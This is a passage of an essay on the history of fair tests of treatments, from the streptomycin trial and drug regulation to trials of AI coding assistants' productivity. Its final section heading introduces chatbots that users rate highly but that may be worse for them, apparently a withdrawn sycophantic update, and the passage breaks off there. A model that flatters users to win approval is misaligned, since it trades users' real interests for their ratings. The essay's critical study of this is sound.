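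The hospital refused, and Codman resigned in 1914. By then he had opened his own small hospital, where he counted 123 errors among 337 patients and published them. In 1915 he showed a Boston medical meeting a cartoon of an ostrich with its head in the sand, and the local medical society asked him to give up his post there. *Ernest Amory Codman, M.D., and End Results of Medical Care* (Neuhauser, 1990) reports that his contemporaries scorned his attempts to evaluate treatment systematically.

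In 1920, Codman also started a national registry of bone cancers through the American College of Surgeons. He repeatedly asked the College's 7,000 members for cases, but most sent none, and he had no way to make them report.

Later registries worked because nearly every hospital took part. Australia began a national registry of joint replacements in 1999, and by 2007 its figures showed that one type of metal hip was failing unusually often. The manufacturer recalled it worldwide in 2010.

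### Public money and a scarce drug

In 1946 Britain could afford only a little streptomycin, a new American antibiotic that killed tuberculosis bacteria in the laboratory. The Medical Research Council, the government's research body, decided how to test it. *A Brief History of the Randomized Controlled Trial* (Meldrum, 2000) explains that most British patients could get the drug only by entering a trial. Austin Bradford Hill, the statistician on the council's committee, argued that it would be unethical not to make a proper comparison, since there was not enough of the drug for everyone and patients with tuberculosis of the lungs often recovered without it.

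*The MRC randomized trial of streptomycin and its legacy* (Crofton, 2004) is an account of the trial's design by a doctor who worked on it. The patients were young people with rapidly worsening tuberculosis in both lungs. All of them received bed rest, the standard treatment, and some were randomly chosen to receive streptomycin as well. No one opened the next numbered envelope, which held a card marked S for streptomycin or C for control, until a central office had decided that the patient was eligible. Three specialists graded the monthly X-rays without knowing who had received the drug. Nobody told the patients that they were in a trial.

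After six months, four of the 55 patients on streptomycin had died (7%), compared with 14 of the 52 on bed rest alone (27%). *A statistical note on the analysis of the 1948 MRC streptomycin trial* (Armitage, 2009) calculates that chance would produce so large a difference less than once in a hundred trials. But over the next six months eight more patients in the streptomycin group died, almost as many as in the other group. The bacteria had become resistant to the drug. Doctors who saw their patients improve for three months and then stopped tracking them would have thought streptomycin far better than it was. Later trials showed that giving a second drug with streptomycin reduced resistance. By 1964 Crofton's team in Edinburgh was curing all its patients with tuberculosis of the lungs.

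The sealed envelopes stopped doctors from predicting what the next patient would get, a problem that had spoiled earlier trials. Researchers had usually relied on alternation, giving the treatment to every second patient. Matthews (2026) recounts an MRC trial of a pneumonia serum in the early 1930s in which doctors put older patients in the untreated group to avoid wasting the serum on them. Hill's report was so damning that the MRC's secretary withheld it even from the doctors who had run the trial.

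Chalmers (2011), in *Why the 1948 MRC trial of streptomycin used treatment allocation*, argues that the researchers used random numbers to stop doctors from foreseeing which treatment the next patient would get, and that statistical theory had little influence on the choice. Matthews agrees about the motive but thinks Hill undervalued the theory. Randomisation also lets researchers calculate how far chance could explain a result, including chance differences between the groups in unmeasured traits.

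In June 1946 the US Veterans Administration began a streptomycin trial without an untreated group, because its organisers feared too few patients would enrol. They could not hold doctors to the agreed treatment, and departures from it increased as supplies of the drug grew. According to Meldrum, the results were unconvincing. In 1947 the Public Health Service avoided such departures by paying only for research that followed its rules.

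### Proof before sale

In the autumn of 1937 an American company, Massengill, sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze. No law required safety tests, and the company had checked the product's flavour but not its safety. Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The FDA could seize it only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. Congress had been debating a stronger drug law for five years and passed it in June 1938. The law required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

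This law kept thalidomide off the American market. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the sedative for the FDA from 1960, refused to clear it without better evidence of safety. In late 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to missing or shortened limbs in newborns. About 10,000 affected babies were eventually born worldwide.

The public outrage helped to pass the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962, which were aimed at a different problem. They required "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug worked, as well as evidence that it was safe. They also applied to drugs already on sale. Between 1966 and 1969, 180 experts reviewed the drugs that the FDA had cleared since 1938. Meldrum notes that good trials usually did not exist, so the panels relied largely on their own clinical judgement and that of their peers. The FDA then ruled on each product, and by 1984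 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 (31%) ineffective. Some of these may have worked even though no one had proved it, but doctors had been prescribing them with confidence.

Manufacturers fought these decisions in court. Upjohn defended Panalba, a combination of two antibiotics, partly by arguing that doctors had prescribed it widely for years. In 1970 a federal appeals court ruled that commercial success and acceptance by the medical profession were not substantial evidence that a drug worked. The court also accepted the FDA's new rules, which required a control group, comparable patients, precautions against bias and a statistical analysis. William Alison had defended bloodletting by appealing to the belief of most practitioners, an argument that no longer had legal force for a drug in the United States.

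The law left large gaps. Surgeons could still introduce an operation without a trial, and doctors could prescribe an approved drug for uses that nobody had tested.

### Watching for harm

Companies usually test a drug on a few thousand people before selling it, which is too few to reveal a harm that affects one person in 10,000. In 1964, after thalidomide, Britain set up the Yellow Card scheme, which asked doctors to post a card to a national committee whenever they suspected a side effect. Many other countries built similar systems. Few of these systems could make doctors report, and in 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir found that in the typical study of such systems, 94% of side effects had gone unreported.

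Practolol, a heart drug that British doctors began prescribing in 1970, damaged some patients' eyes. The Yellow Card committee received hardly any reports of this until an eye doctor published a series of cases, and then it received a great many. Doctors had been seeing the damage without connecting it to the drug.

A monitoring board can act much faster, while a trial is still running. Its members are independent of the doctors treating the patients, and they review the results at intervals while those doctors remain blinded. In 1967 a committee under the statistician Bernard Greenberg recommended independent advisers for large trials funded by the US National Heart Institute. The Coronary Drug Project, which tested several drugs in men who had survived a heart attack, was one of the first trials to have such a board. In 1970 the researchers stopped the high-dose oestrogen treatment because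 the men taking it were having more heart trouble than those on the placebo.

The British epidemiologist Archie Cochrane told a story that shows why specialists should not judge such results alone. In early figures from a trial of care after heart attacks, patients treated at home did slightly better than those sent to a hospital's coronary unit, though the difference could easily have been luck. Cochrane showed a group of cardiologists the figures with the two columns swapped, so that hospital care seemed better. They told him the trial was unethical and had to stop at once. When he then showed them the true figures and asked whether they wanted to close the coronary units, nobody answered.

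Doctors sometimes kept prescribing a drug after researchers had withdrawn it from a trial. In 1969 researchers running an American diabetes trial withdrew tolbutamide, a pill that lowers blood sugar, after 26 of the 204 patients on it had died of heart or blood-vessel disease, compared with ten of 205 on placebo. Meldrum describes how practising doctors, who had seen their patients feel better on the pill, attacked the trial and went on prescribing it. Legal challenges kept a warning off the label until 1984. The doctors may have been partly right, because a large British trial published in 1998 found no increase in heart deaths with similar drugs.

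### Bringing the evidence together

Even a good trial can change little if doctors do not know about it or prefer a more encouraging one. Chalmers's earlier essay *Why fair tests are needed* (2006) gives the example of diethylstilboestrol, a synthetic hormone that was supposed to prevent miscarriage. Careful trials had suggested it was useless, but weaker studies and aggressive marketing led doctors to prescribe it to millions of pregnant women over several decades. Some of the women's daughters developed vaginal cancer.

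In *Effectiveness and Efficiency* (1972), Cochrane argued that the National Health Service should pay for treatments that randomised trials had shown to work. In 1979 he criticised doctors for having no regularly updated summaries of all the trials in each specialty. He ranked the specialties by how well they used trials, placing tuberculosis first and obstetrics last.

Iain Chalmers and his colleagues in Oxford began collecting every trial they could find on pregnancy and birth for use in systematic reviews. In a systematic review, researchers search for all the relevant trials, judge their quality by rules set beforehand, and combine the results where they are similar enough. One of the Oxford reviews covered steroids for women about to give birth prematurely, which help the baby's lungs to mature. The first trial, in New Zealand in 1972, had found fewer deaths among the babies. Several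 later trials were too small to be convincing alone, but together they left little doubt that the treatment worked. Yet in the early 1990s fewer than one in five eligible American women were getting it, and the US National Institutes of Health did not recommend its wide use until 1994.

Chalmers helped found the Cochrane Collaboration in 1993 to do the same for all of medicine. The Collaboration has no power over doctors, but bodies that do have power use its reviews. In England, for example, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, founded in 1999, uses systematic reviews when it decides which new treatments the health service must fund.

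A review can still mislead if researchers have hidden the disappointing trials. The deaths in the lorcainide trial, for example, stayed unpublished for 13 years. In 1986 the cancer researcher John Simes showed how leaving out unpublished trials could change the apparent value of chemotherapy, and called for an international register of trials. Little happened until 2004, when New York State sued GlaxoSmithKline for concealing trials of an antidepressant in children. A few months later the editors of leading medical journals announced that from July 2005 they would publish a new trial only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. Between May and October 2005 the number of trials on the main American register rose from 13,153 to 22,714.

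Registration also makes it harder for researchers to choose the most flattering outcome after seeing the results. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with two of 25 published afterwards, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. The drop suggests that registration made a difference, but standard care had also improved by then, which made it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit.

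Enforcement has been weak. A 2007 US law requires many researchers to post their results within a year of finishing a trial. In 2020, Nicholas DeVito and colleagues found that only 41% of 4,209 trials had met the deadline and 36% had posted no results. The FDA could have fined violators more than $10,000 a day but had not fined anyone.

### How often trials overturn established practice

A medical reversal occurs when a better study finds that an established treatment is no better than what it replaced, or is worse. In *A decade of reversal*, Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013) read every original article that a leading medical journal published from 2001 to 2010. Of 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 (40%) reversed it and 138 (38%) confirmed it. The other 79 were inconclusive.

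Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, found 396 reversals among 3,017 randomised trials published up to 2017, or 13%. Many of those trials tested new treatments, which cannot be reversed. Of the 1,644 trials that tested an established practice, 24% reversed it. The share was lower in cancer journals, where *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* counts 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices, or 13%.

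Reversal rates of between an eighth and two-fifths do not show how much of medicine fails to work. Researchers are more likely to test practices they doubt, and editors at leading journals like surprising results. Both tendencies raise the share of reversals. Many other practices have never had a good trial, so nobody knows how they would fare in one. *The reversal of cardiology practices* reports that only 11% of the recommendations in American heart guidelines rested on the best grade of evidence.

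Many reversals concern treatments that were more useless than dangerous. Hospitals put tight stockings on stroke patients to prevent blood clots in the legs. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, 10.0% of those with stockings had clots, compared with 10.5% of those without. The stockings did raise the rate of unwanted effects, from 1% of patients to 5%.

Some of the reversals are themselves doubtful. Herrera-Perez and colleagues count yearly mammograms for women in their forties as reversed, based on a British trial of 160,921 women. The women offered mammograms had 17% fewer deaths from breast cancer, with a confidence interval from 34% fewer to 4% more. That result did not prove a benefit, but it was compatible with a valuable one. In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended mammograms every two years from the age of 40. Systematic reviews confirmed only 53% of the 396 reversals.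 For the rest, the reviews were inconclusive or did not exist.

Companies rarely paid for the studies that overturned established practices. Industry was the sole funder of 9% of the reversal studies that Herrera-Perez and colleagues found, although it funded between 35% and 49% of the trials registered from 2006 to 2014. A company whose product is already selling has little to gain from testing it again, so someone else has to fund those tests.

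New treatments also do worse in trials than many people expect. In *New treatments compared to established treatments in randomized trials*, Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues (2012) combined the results of 743 publicly funded trials with almost 300,000 patients. New treatments beat established ones only slightly more than half the time, and seldom by much. The University of South Florida (2012) reported the same pattern in trials going back five decades. In a smaller set of British trials, *Treatment success in pragmatic randomised controlled trials* found that the new treatment did better in 61% of comparisons, but by a statistically significant margin in only 19%.

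A success rate like this is partly a sign that researchers are behaving well. Cochrane's *New treatments versus established treatments in randomized trials* explains that doctors and patients should agree to randomization only when they are unsure which treatment is better. If new treatments nearly always won, patients in the other group would be getting treatment that everyone expected to be worse. Medicine can still progress at this rate because doctors can keep the treatments that prove better and drop the rest. Djulbegovic and colleagues caution that they covered less than 1% of all trials and none with commercial sponsors.

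### Vioxx

The painkiller Vioxx won FDA approval and went on sale in 1999. Its maker, Merck, had designed it to relieve arthritis without causing the stomach bleeding that older painkillers can cause. In a trial of about 8,000 patients published in 2000, serious stomach problems were half as common with Vioxx as with naproxen, an older drug. But 20 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. Because the trial had no placebo group, it could not show whether naproxen was preventing heart attacks or Vioxx was causing them.

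Reports from doctors were little help, because heart attacks are too common in older people with arthritis to make anyone suspect a painkiller. The answer came from a placebo-controlled trial that Merck was running to test whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events affected 46 of 1,287 patients on the drug and 26 of 1,299 on placebo. The monitoring board recommended stopping the trial, and Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004. David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

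Peter Jüni and colleagues in Switzerland later combined the Vioxx trials in the order they had finished. By the end of 2000, the pooled results already showed about twice as many heart attacks with Vioxx as with the comparison drugs or placebos. No one had been responsible for repeating this calculation each time a new trial came in.

The Vioxx delay was short by historical standards, as a few cases show:

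| Practice | First strong evidence | Official action or change | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citrus for scurvy | Lind's experiment, 1747 | Royal Navy orders juice, 1795 | 48 years |
| Diethylstilboestrol in pregnancy | Trial finds no benefit, 1953 | FDA warns against it, 1971 | 18 years |
| Steroids before premature birth | New Zealand trial, 1972 | US recommendation, 1994 | 22 years |
| Drugs to suppress extra heartbeats | Lorcainide trial, 1980 | Board stops two drugs, 1989 | 9 years |
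| Vioxx | Pooled trials, end of 2000 | Merck withdraws it, 2004 | 4 years |

The table does not prove that medicine now corrects itself faster, because it lists well-known cases, not a representative sample. The FDA acted on diethylstilboestrol because doctors had found cancers in the daughters of women who had taken it. By then, 18 years had passed since the trial showed there was no reason to take the drug.

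### The cost of waiting for proof

Requiring proof can also kill people by keeping a good drug from patients who need it. The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case against the 1962 law in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies introduced about 41 new drugs a year in the United States between 1951 and 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman argued that few of the drugs sold before 1962 had been ineffective, and that doctors soon stopped prescribing those that were. He estimated that the law's net cost to patients was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on their drug spending.

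His critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962 and had also fallen in countries without such a law. Henry Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain, which did not yet require proof that drugs worked. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. The law could therefore explain part of the American decline, but probably not all of it.

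Peltzman's belief that doctors quickly recognise ineffective drugs is harder to defend. He relied largely on changes in the sales of new drugs, which show whether doctors liked a drug. The FDA's review of older drugs and the later reversals suggest that doctors often keep liking treatments that do not work. Peltzman also checked his conclusion against the opinions of hospitals and expert panels, but experts had approved of many of the reversed treatments too.

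Delaying a good drug also harms people, and they are even harder to identify than the victims of a bad drug. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol could save 10,000 American lives a year if the FDA allowed it. Practolol turned out to damage patients' eyes. But timolol, a related drug without this problem, greatly reduced deaths after heart attacks in a Norwegian trial published in 1981, and the FDA approved it for that use the same year. If an earlier trial had settled the question, many people might have lived longer.

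A better-funded regulator can decide faster without lowering its standard of proof. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster decisions had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. The loss would have been at most about 56,000 years of life, even if the fees were to blame for all the harm from drugs that the FDA approved in this period and companies later withdrew.

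Accepting weaker evidence is riskier. During the AIDS epidemic, activists asked researchers to judge drugs by a surrogate endpoint, the number of certain immune cells in the blood, instead of waiting to see who died. That was a reasonable request from people with a fatal disease and no good treatment. In 1992 the FDA created a faster route to approval for drugs that treat serious illnesses, based on such surrogates. *Clinical Trial Evidence Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval* reports that 74% of the trials behind accelerated approvals of cancer drugs between 2000 and 2016 had no parallel control group. The FDA used this route to approve Avastin for advanced breast cancer in 2008, but withdrew the approval in 2011 after later trials found that the drug did not help these patients live longer. Herrera-Perez and colleagues put its cost at $88,000 a year for each patient.

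### What else corrected medicine

Some historians warn against giving randomised trials too much of the credit. In *Assessing the Gold Standard*, Bothwell, Greene and colleagues (2016) accept that trials have often worked well, but stress their many limitations and the economic and political forces that shape medical knowledge. In *The Emergence of the Randomized, Controlled Trial*, Bothwell and Podolsky (2016) describe trials partly as a way of restraining the market in medicines. *NEJM Article On Randomized Clinical Trials* (2016) replies that a method can have flaws and still work.

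The history of these institutions supports both sides. Doctors adopted penicillin without randomised trials because its effects were so dramatic, and alert doctors, rather than a trial, exposed the harm done by thalidomide. *Unravelling the 'Tangled Web'* (2015) points out that even after streptomycin, doctors treating tuberculosis were still combining drugs with bed rest and chest surgery through the 1950s, which made it hard to tell what was best. Crofton and other Scottish doctors did not publish a trial of bed rest itself until 1960, and found no evidence that it helped.

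But for treatments with moderate effects, pressure from patients and dissenting doctors seldom changed practice without a trial. From the 1890s surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and much of the tissue around it. By the 1970s many women, and some surgeons, were arguing that removing only the tumour would be just as safe. Most cancer specialists disagreed until the surgeon Bernard Fisher ran a randomised trial funded by the US National Cancer Institute. After 12 years, women who had only the tumour removed were as likely to be alive as women who had the whole breast removed.

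## AI coding assistants

AI coding assistants write, edit and test computer code at a programmer's request. Programmers use them every day and can often tell within hours whether the code works, but they cannot know how long a task they finished with AI would have taken without it. In 2025 the nonprofit research group METR measured the difference in a randomised trial and found that experienced programmers believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. Within a year, better tools had made that result out of date.

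### The trial of early 2025

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe an uplift study, an experiment on how access to an AI system changes what people can do. They recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

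Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks took two hours on average.

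| Source of the estimate | Change in time when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| 34 economists' forecast | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Measured result | +19% (confidence interval +2% to +39%) |

The developers were reasonably good at judging how long tasks would take. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, where 1 would be perfect. But they thought AI sped them up when it slowed them down, and they still thought so after many hours of using it. The economists and machine-learning experts misjudged the effect by even more, although the researchers had offered to pay them for accuracy.

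The measured result came from the developers' own reports, after each task, of how long they had spent writing the code and then making any changes a reviewer asked for. The developers knew when they were using AI, which could have biased their reports. But they believed AI was saving them time, so any bias would probably have made it look faster than it was. The researchers also had screen recordings of much of the work, and other ways of measuring the time gave similar results.

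The raw average time was 34% longer for tasks done with AI. Judging by the developers' forecasts, the tasks randomly assigned to AI happened to be somewhat harder, and correcting for this reduced the figure to 19%. With only 16 developers, the estimate was imprecise, and the true slowdown could have been very small.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add. The projects were large and complicated, and much of the knowledge needed to work on them was not written down where the AI could read it. The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its work. The fifth cause was the developers' optimism. They could have avoided the slowdown by working without the AI, but they kept using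 it because they expected it to help.

Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort. The researchers could not tell whether this contributed to the slowdown, but it might help explain why nobody noticed the slowdown. Like the patients who breathed more easily after bleeding, the developers may have taken real relief as a sign of a better result.

The researchers warned against applying the result too widely. They thought AI might already save time on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that later models might speed up even these developers.

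### Why the follow-up trial broke down

METR began a second trial in August 2025. By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code, which can carry out a whole task with little supervision. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reported that the new data did not reliably measure the tools' effect on productivity.

The trial had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, AI reduced task time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, it reduced task time by 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

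METR (2026) thought both estimates were probably too low because the trial was missing the people and tasks that AI helps most. More developers than before refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing.

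This selection effect could be large. Suppose a developer has 100 hours of work and submits 70 of them to a trial, which finds that AI saves 4% of the time. If AI would halve the time for the other 30 hours, all the work would take about 82 hours with AI, a saving of about 18%, which is more than four times what the trial found.

METR's argument depends partly on developers being right about which tasks AI helps with, and the first trial is a reason to doubt their judgement. But a developer who expects AI to cut a task from 20 hours to two would have to be very wrong for AI not to help at all. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were only very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

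The first trial probably had some of the same problem. One participant, who wrote *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, avoided submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to attempt without AI. The developer could believe that AI was a hindrance in February 2025, but found this much harder to believe of the models released a few months later.

Unlike most patients in the streptomycin trial, the developers in METR's second trial could get the treatment without taking part. Joining the trial meant giving up AI for half their tasks, which was a real sacrifice. Agents also made it harder to measure the time spent on a task, since a developer might work on something else while an agent ran.

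### Quoting the 19%

The first trial's result was still circulating as news in July 2026, long after METR had begun replacing it. That month, Sina's *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (2026) reported in its headline that writing code with AI lowers developers' efficiency by 19%. That figure is slightly wrong, because someone who takes 19% longer over each task does about 16% less in an hour. Treating it as a lasting fact about AI is a worse mistake. A drug trial stays relevant for decades because the drug remains the same chemical, but companies replace the models in a coding tool every few months. Critics who quote the 19% as current are describing the tools of early 2025, used by 16 people on code they already knew extremely well.

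Enthusiasts have misused the second trial in much the same way. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, responded to posts claiming that METR had now found an 18% productivity boost. That figure came from ten developers in a trial that METR considered unreliable.

The first trial is still good evidence that experienced people can be wrong about whether a tool is helping them. After the trial, the participants' estimate of the tool's effect was about 40 percentage points from the measured result. Newer models may have turned the slowdown into a gain, but it is no easier for developers to tell how long a task would have taken without AI.

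### What developers say they gain

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and managers. The median respondent said AI made their work three times as fast. METR asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Respondents expected the value to reach 2.5 times what it would be without AI by March 2027.

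METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Knowing about the first trial may have made them more realistic, or it may have influenced them too much. Their work may also differ from other people's. METR leaned weakly towards the first explanation.

There are other reasons to doubt the high figures. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI. The researchers looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Two had published work that the researchers could inspect, and the researchers were confident that both claims were too high. Respondents also recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR was measuring a slowdown in its first trial. The trial and the survey covered different people doing different work, so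 the two results don't directly contradict each other.

The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. This suggests that people sincerely believe in the tools, but it doesn't show that the tools help, since patients also paid for treatments that did them no good.

Even a correct answer about speed can exaggerate the value of AI, because people change what they work on when some tasks become cheaper. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Each takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but does nothing for documents:

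- The old day's work now takes six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%.
- If the engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, the day produces four documents and eight pull requests. These would have taken 12 hours without AI, a gain of 50%.

The gain in value should be between 33% and 50%. The 33% is too low because it leaves out the benefit of doing more of the work that AI speeds up. The 50% is too high because the engineer would not have spent 12 hours on that mix of work without AI, and the extra pull requests may be worth less than the first four. If value were the square root of the number of documents multiplied by the number of pull requests, it would rise by 41%. The gap between the two time-based figures grows as AI improves. If a pull request took five hours without AI and one hour with it, the gain would be 67% based on the time for the old work and 200% based on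 the time for the new work, while value would rise by 124% under the same formula.

These limits assume that people know where AI saves them time and choose their work accordingly. METR notes that in practice people act on their perception of the savings, which may be wrong. Its researchers call low-value projects that people take on only because AI has made them quick "Cadillac tasks".

In February 2026 METR tried to avoid relying on self-reports by having an AI model read 5,305 records of seven staff members working with Claude Code and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 13, but the researcher who did the analysis believed the true productivity gain was substantially lower. Epoch AI, another research group, treats its own estimate of the time saved as an upper bound because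 engineers without AI would build less or build differently.

### From more code to more software

A company's records can show whether its developers produce more, without relying on what they say. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output of pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, so the company roughly met its target after ten months.

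Some of that increase might have happened without AI. Developers who adopted the tools early were already much more productive than their colleagues, so comparing users with non-users would have exaggerated the benefit. To avoid this, He and colleagues compared each developer with their own earlier months, and used developers whose AI use had not changed to estimate the effect of other changes at the company. They found an immediate increase of about 12% when a developer started using AI. At the level of use reached by April 2026, the increase was about 46%. The rest of the doubling occurred across all developers at once, and AI may or may not have caused it.

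The typical pull request nearly doubled in length, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The gain was 44% in newer parts of the code but only 12% in parts that predated 2022, and the smaller gain could have been chance. This may help explain why METR found a slowdown among developers working on old projects. The company was also an unusually favourable place for AI. It put no limit on spending, and its monthly bill for Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months.

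More pull requests do not necessarily mean better software. The share that developers later reversed did not rise, but reversal is only a surrogate endpoint for quality, and many faults would not lead to it. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%, while AI systems did more of the reviewing. If the code that no human reviewed contains problems that take years to matter, the study was too short to find them.

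Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the effect of AI further, to finished software and the people who use it. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, before the tools had spread so widely. This table gives the combined effect of the three generations of tools they studied, from those that complete a line of code to agents that work alone:

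| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Level with AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

A company that measured its programmers by lines of code would think AI had made them 17 times as productive, while its users would see 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to bottlenecks, because people still have to review, combine and release the code. If writing code takes half the time needed for a release and people do the rest at their old speed, writing it instantly would at most double the number of releases. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar pattern at 718 companies, where reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision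 after the companies adopted AI agents.

Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps in four large online marketplaces. The number of new apps had grown overall since mid-2025, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The marketplaces also don't include software that companies write for themselves, which could account for much of the value.

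These studies did not randomise developers. People may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy project, and matching cannot fully correct for that. Still, a 30% increase in releases would be a large benefit by the standards of most new tools, though it is far smaller than the increase in code.

AI companies may be gaining more. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. In July METR calculated that, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, this would make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. The square-root formula from the engineer's example gives a factor of 2.8 for eight times the code and no change in other work.

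METR then looked for the effect in Anthropic's products. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the assessment, which METR published in November after 11 weeks of work. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times that pace depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

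### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

Some jobs now go so much faster with AI that a trial would add little. Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, was written mostly in the programming language Zig until 2026. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. The translation took 11 days in May. Sumner supervised about 64 copies of Claude working at once, some writing code and others checking it for mistakes.

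Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. One engineer working for 11 days is roughly a hundredth of that labor. Even if his estimate is five times too high, the difference is still twentyfold, well above the tenfold difference that Glasziou and colleagues suggested for accepting a treatment without a trial. The outcome without the treatment, here an AI assistant, is also predictable, because nobody expects one person to rewrite half a million lines of code by hand in 11 days.

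Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he had an interest in the project's success. But other people can check much of what he reports. He says the new version passed all of Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks, on six platforms, and that his team didn't remove or skip any. Anthropic has used the new version in Claude Code since June. The programmer Simon Willison found a Bun version number in his own copy of Claude Code that was newer than Bun's latest official release, as Sumner's account implied (Willison, 2026).

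A single success cannot show how often such projects work, and this one suited AI unusually well. The old program defined exactly what the new one had to do, whereas most programming starts with a less precise goal. Claude could also see from the tests whenever it had failed.

The time saved is also a poor measure of what the rewrite was worth. Sumner writes that without AI his team would never have spent a year on it and would have kept fixing bugs one at a time. The benefit is therefore the difference between the new Bun and the old one with those continued fixes, which is much harder to measure than three years of engineers' time. The new version fixed 128 bugs, used less memory and ran 2% to 5% faster in Sumner's tests. The translation also introduced 19 known bugs, since fixed, and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

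## Chatbots and AI tutors that users rate highly

Programmers can often tell within hours whether code works. It takes much longer to learn whether a chatbot's advice was good for someone's marriage, or whether a pupil who solved equations with an AI tutor can solve them alone. Meanwhile, companies judge these products by how much people like them and how well people perform while using them. Both measures are surrogate endpoints, like the steadier heartbeat that doctors looked for when they prescribed drugs after heart attacks. In some randomised trials, the product that scored better on such measures was worse for its users.

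### The update that OpenAI withdrew

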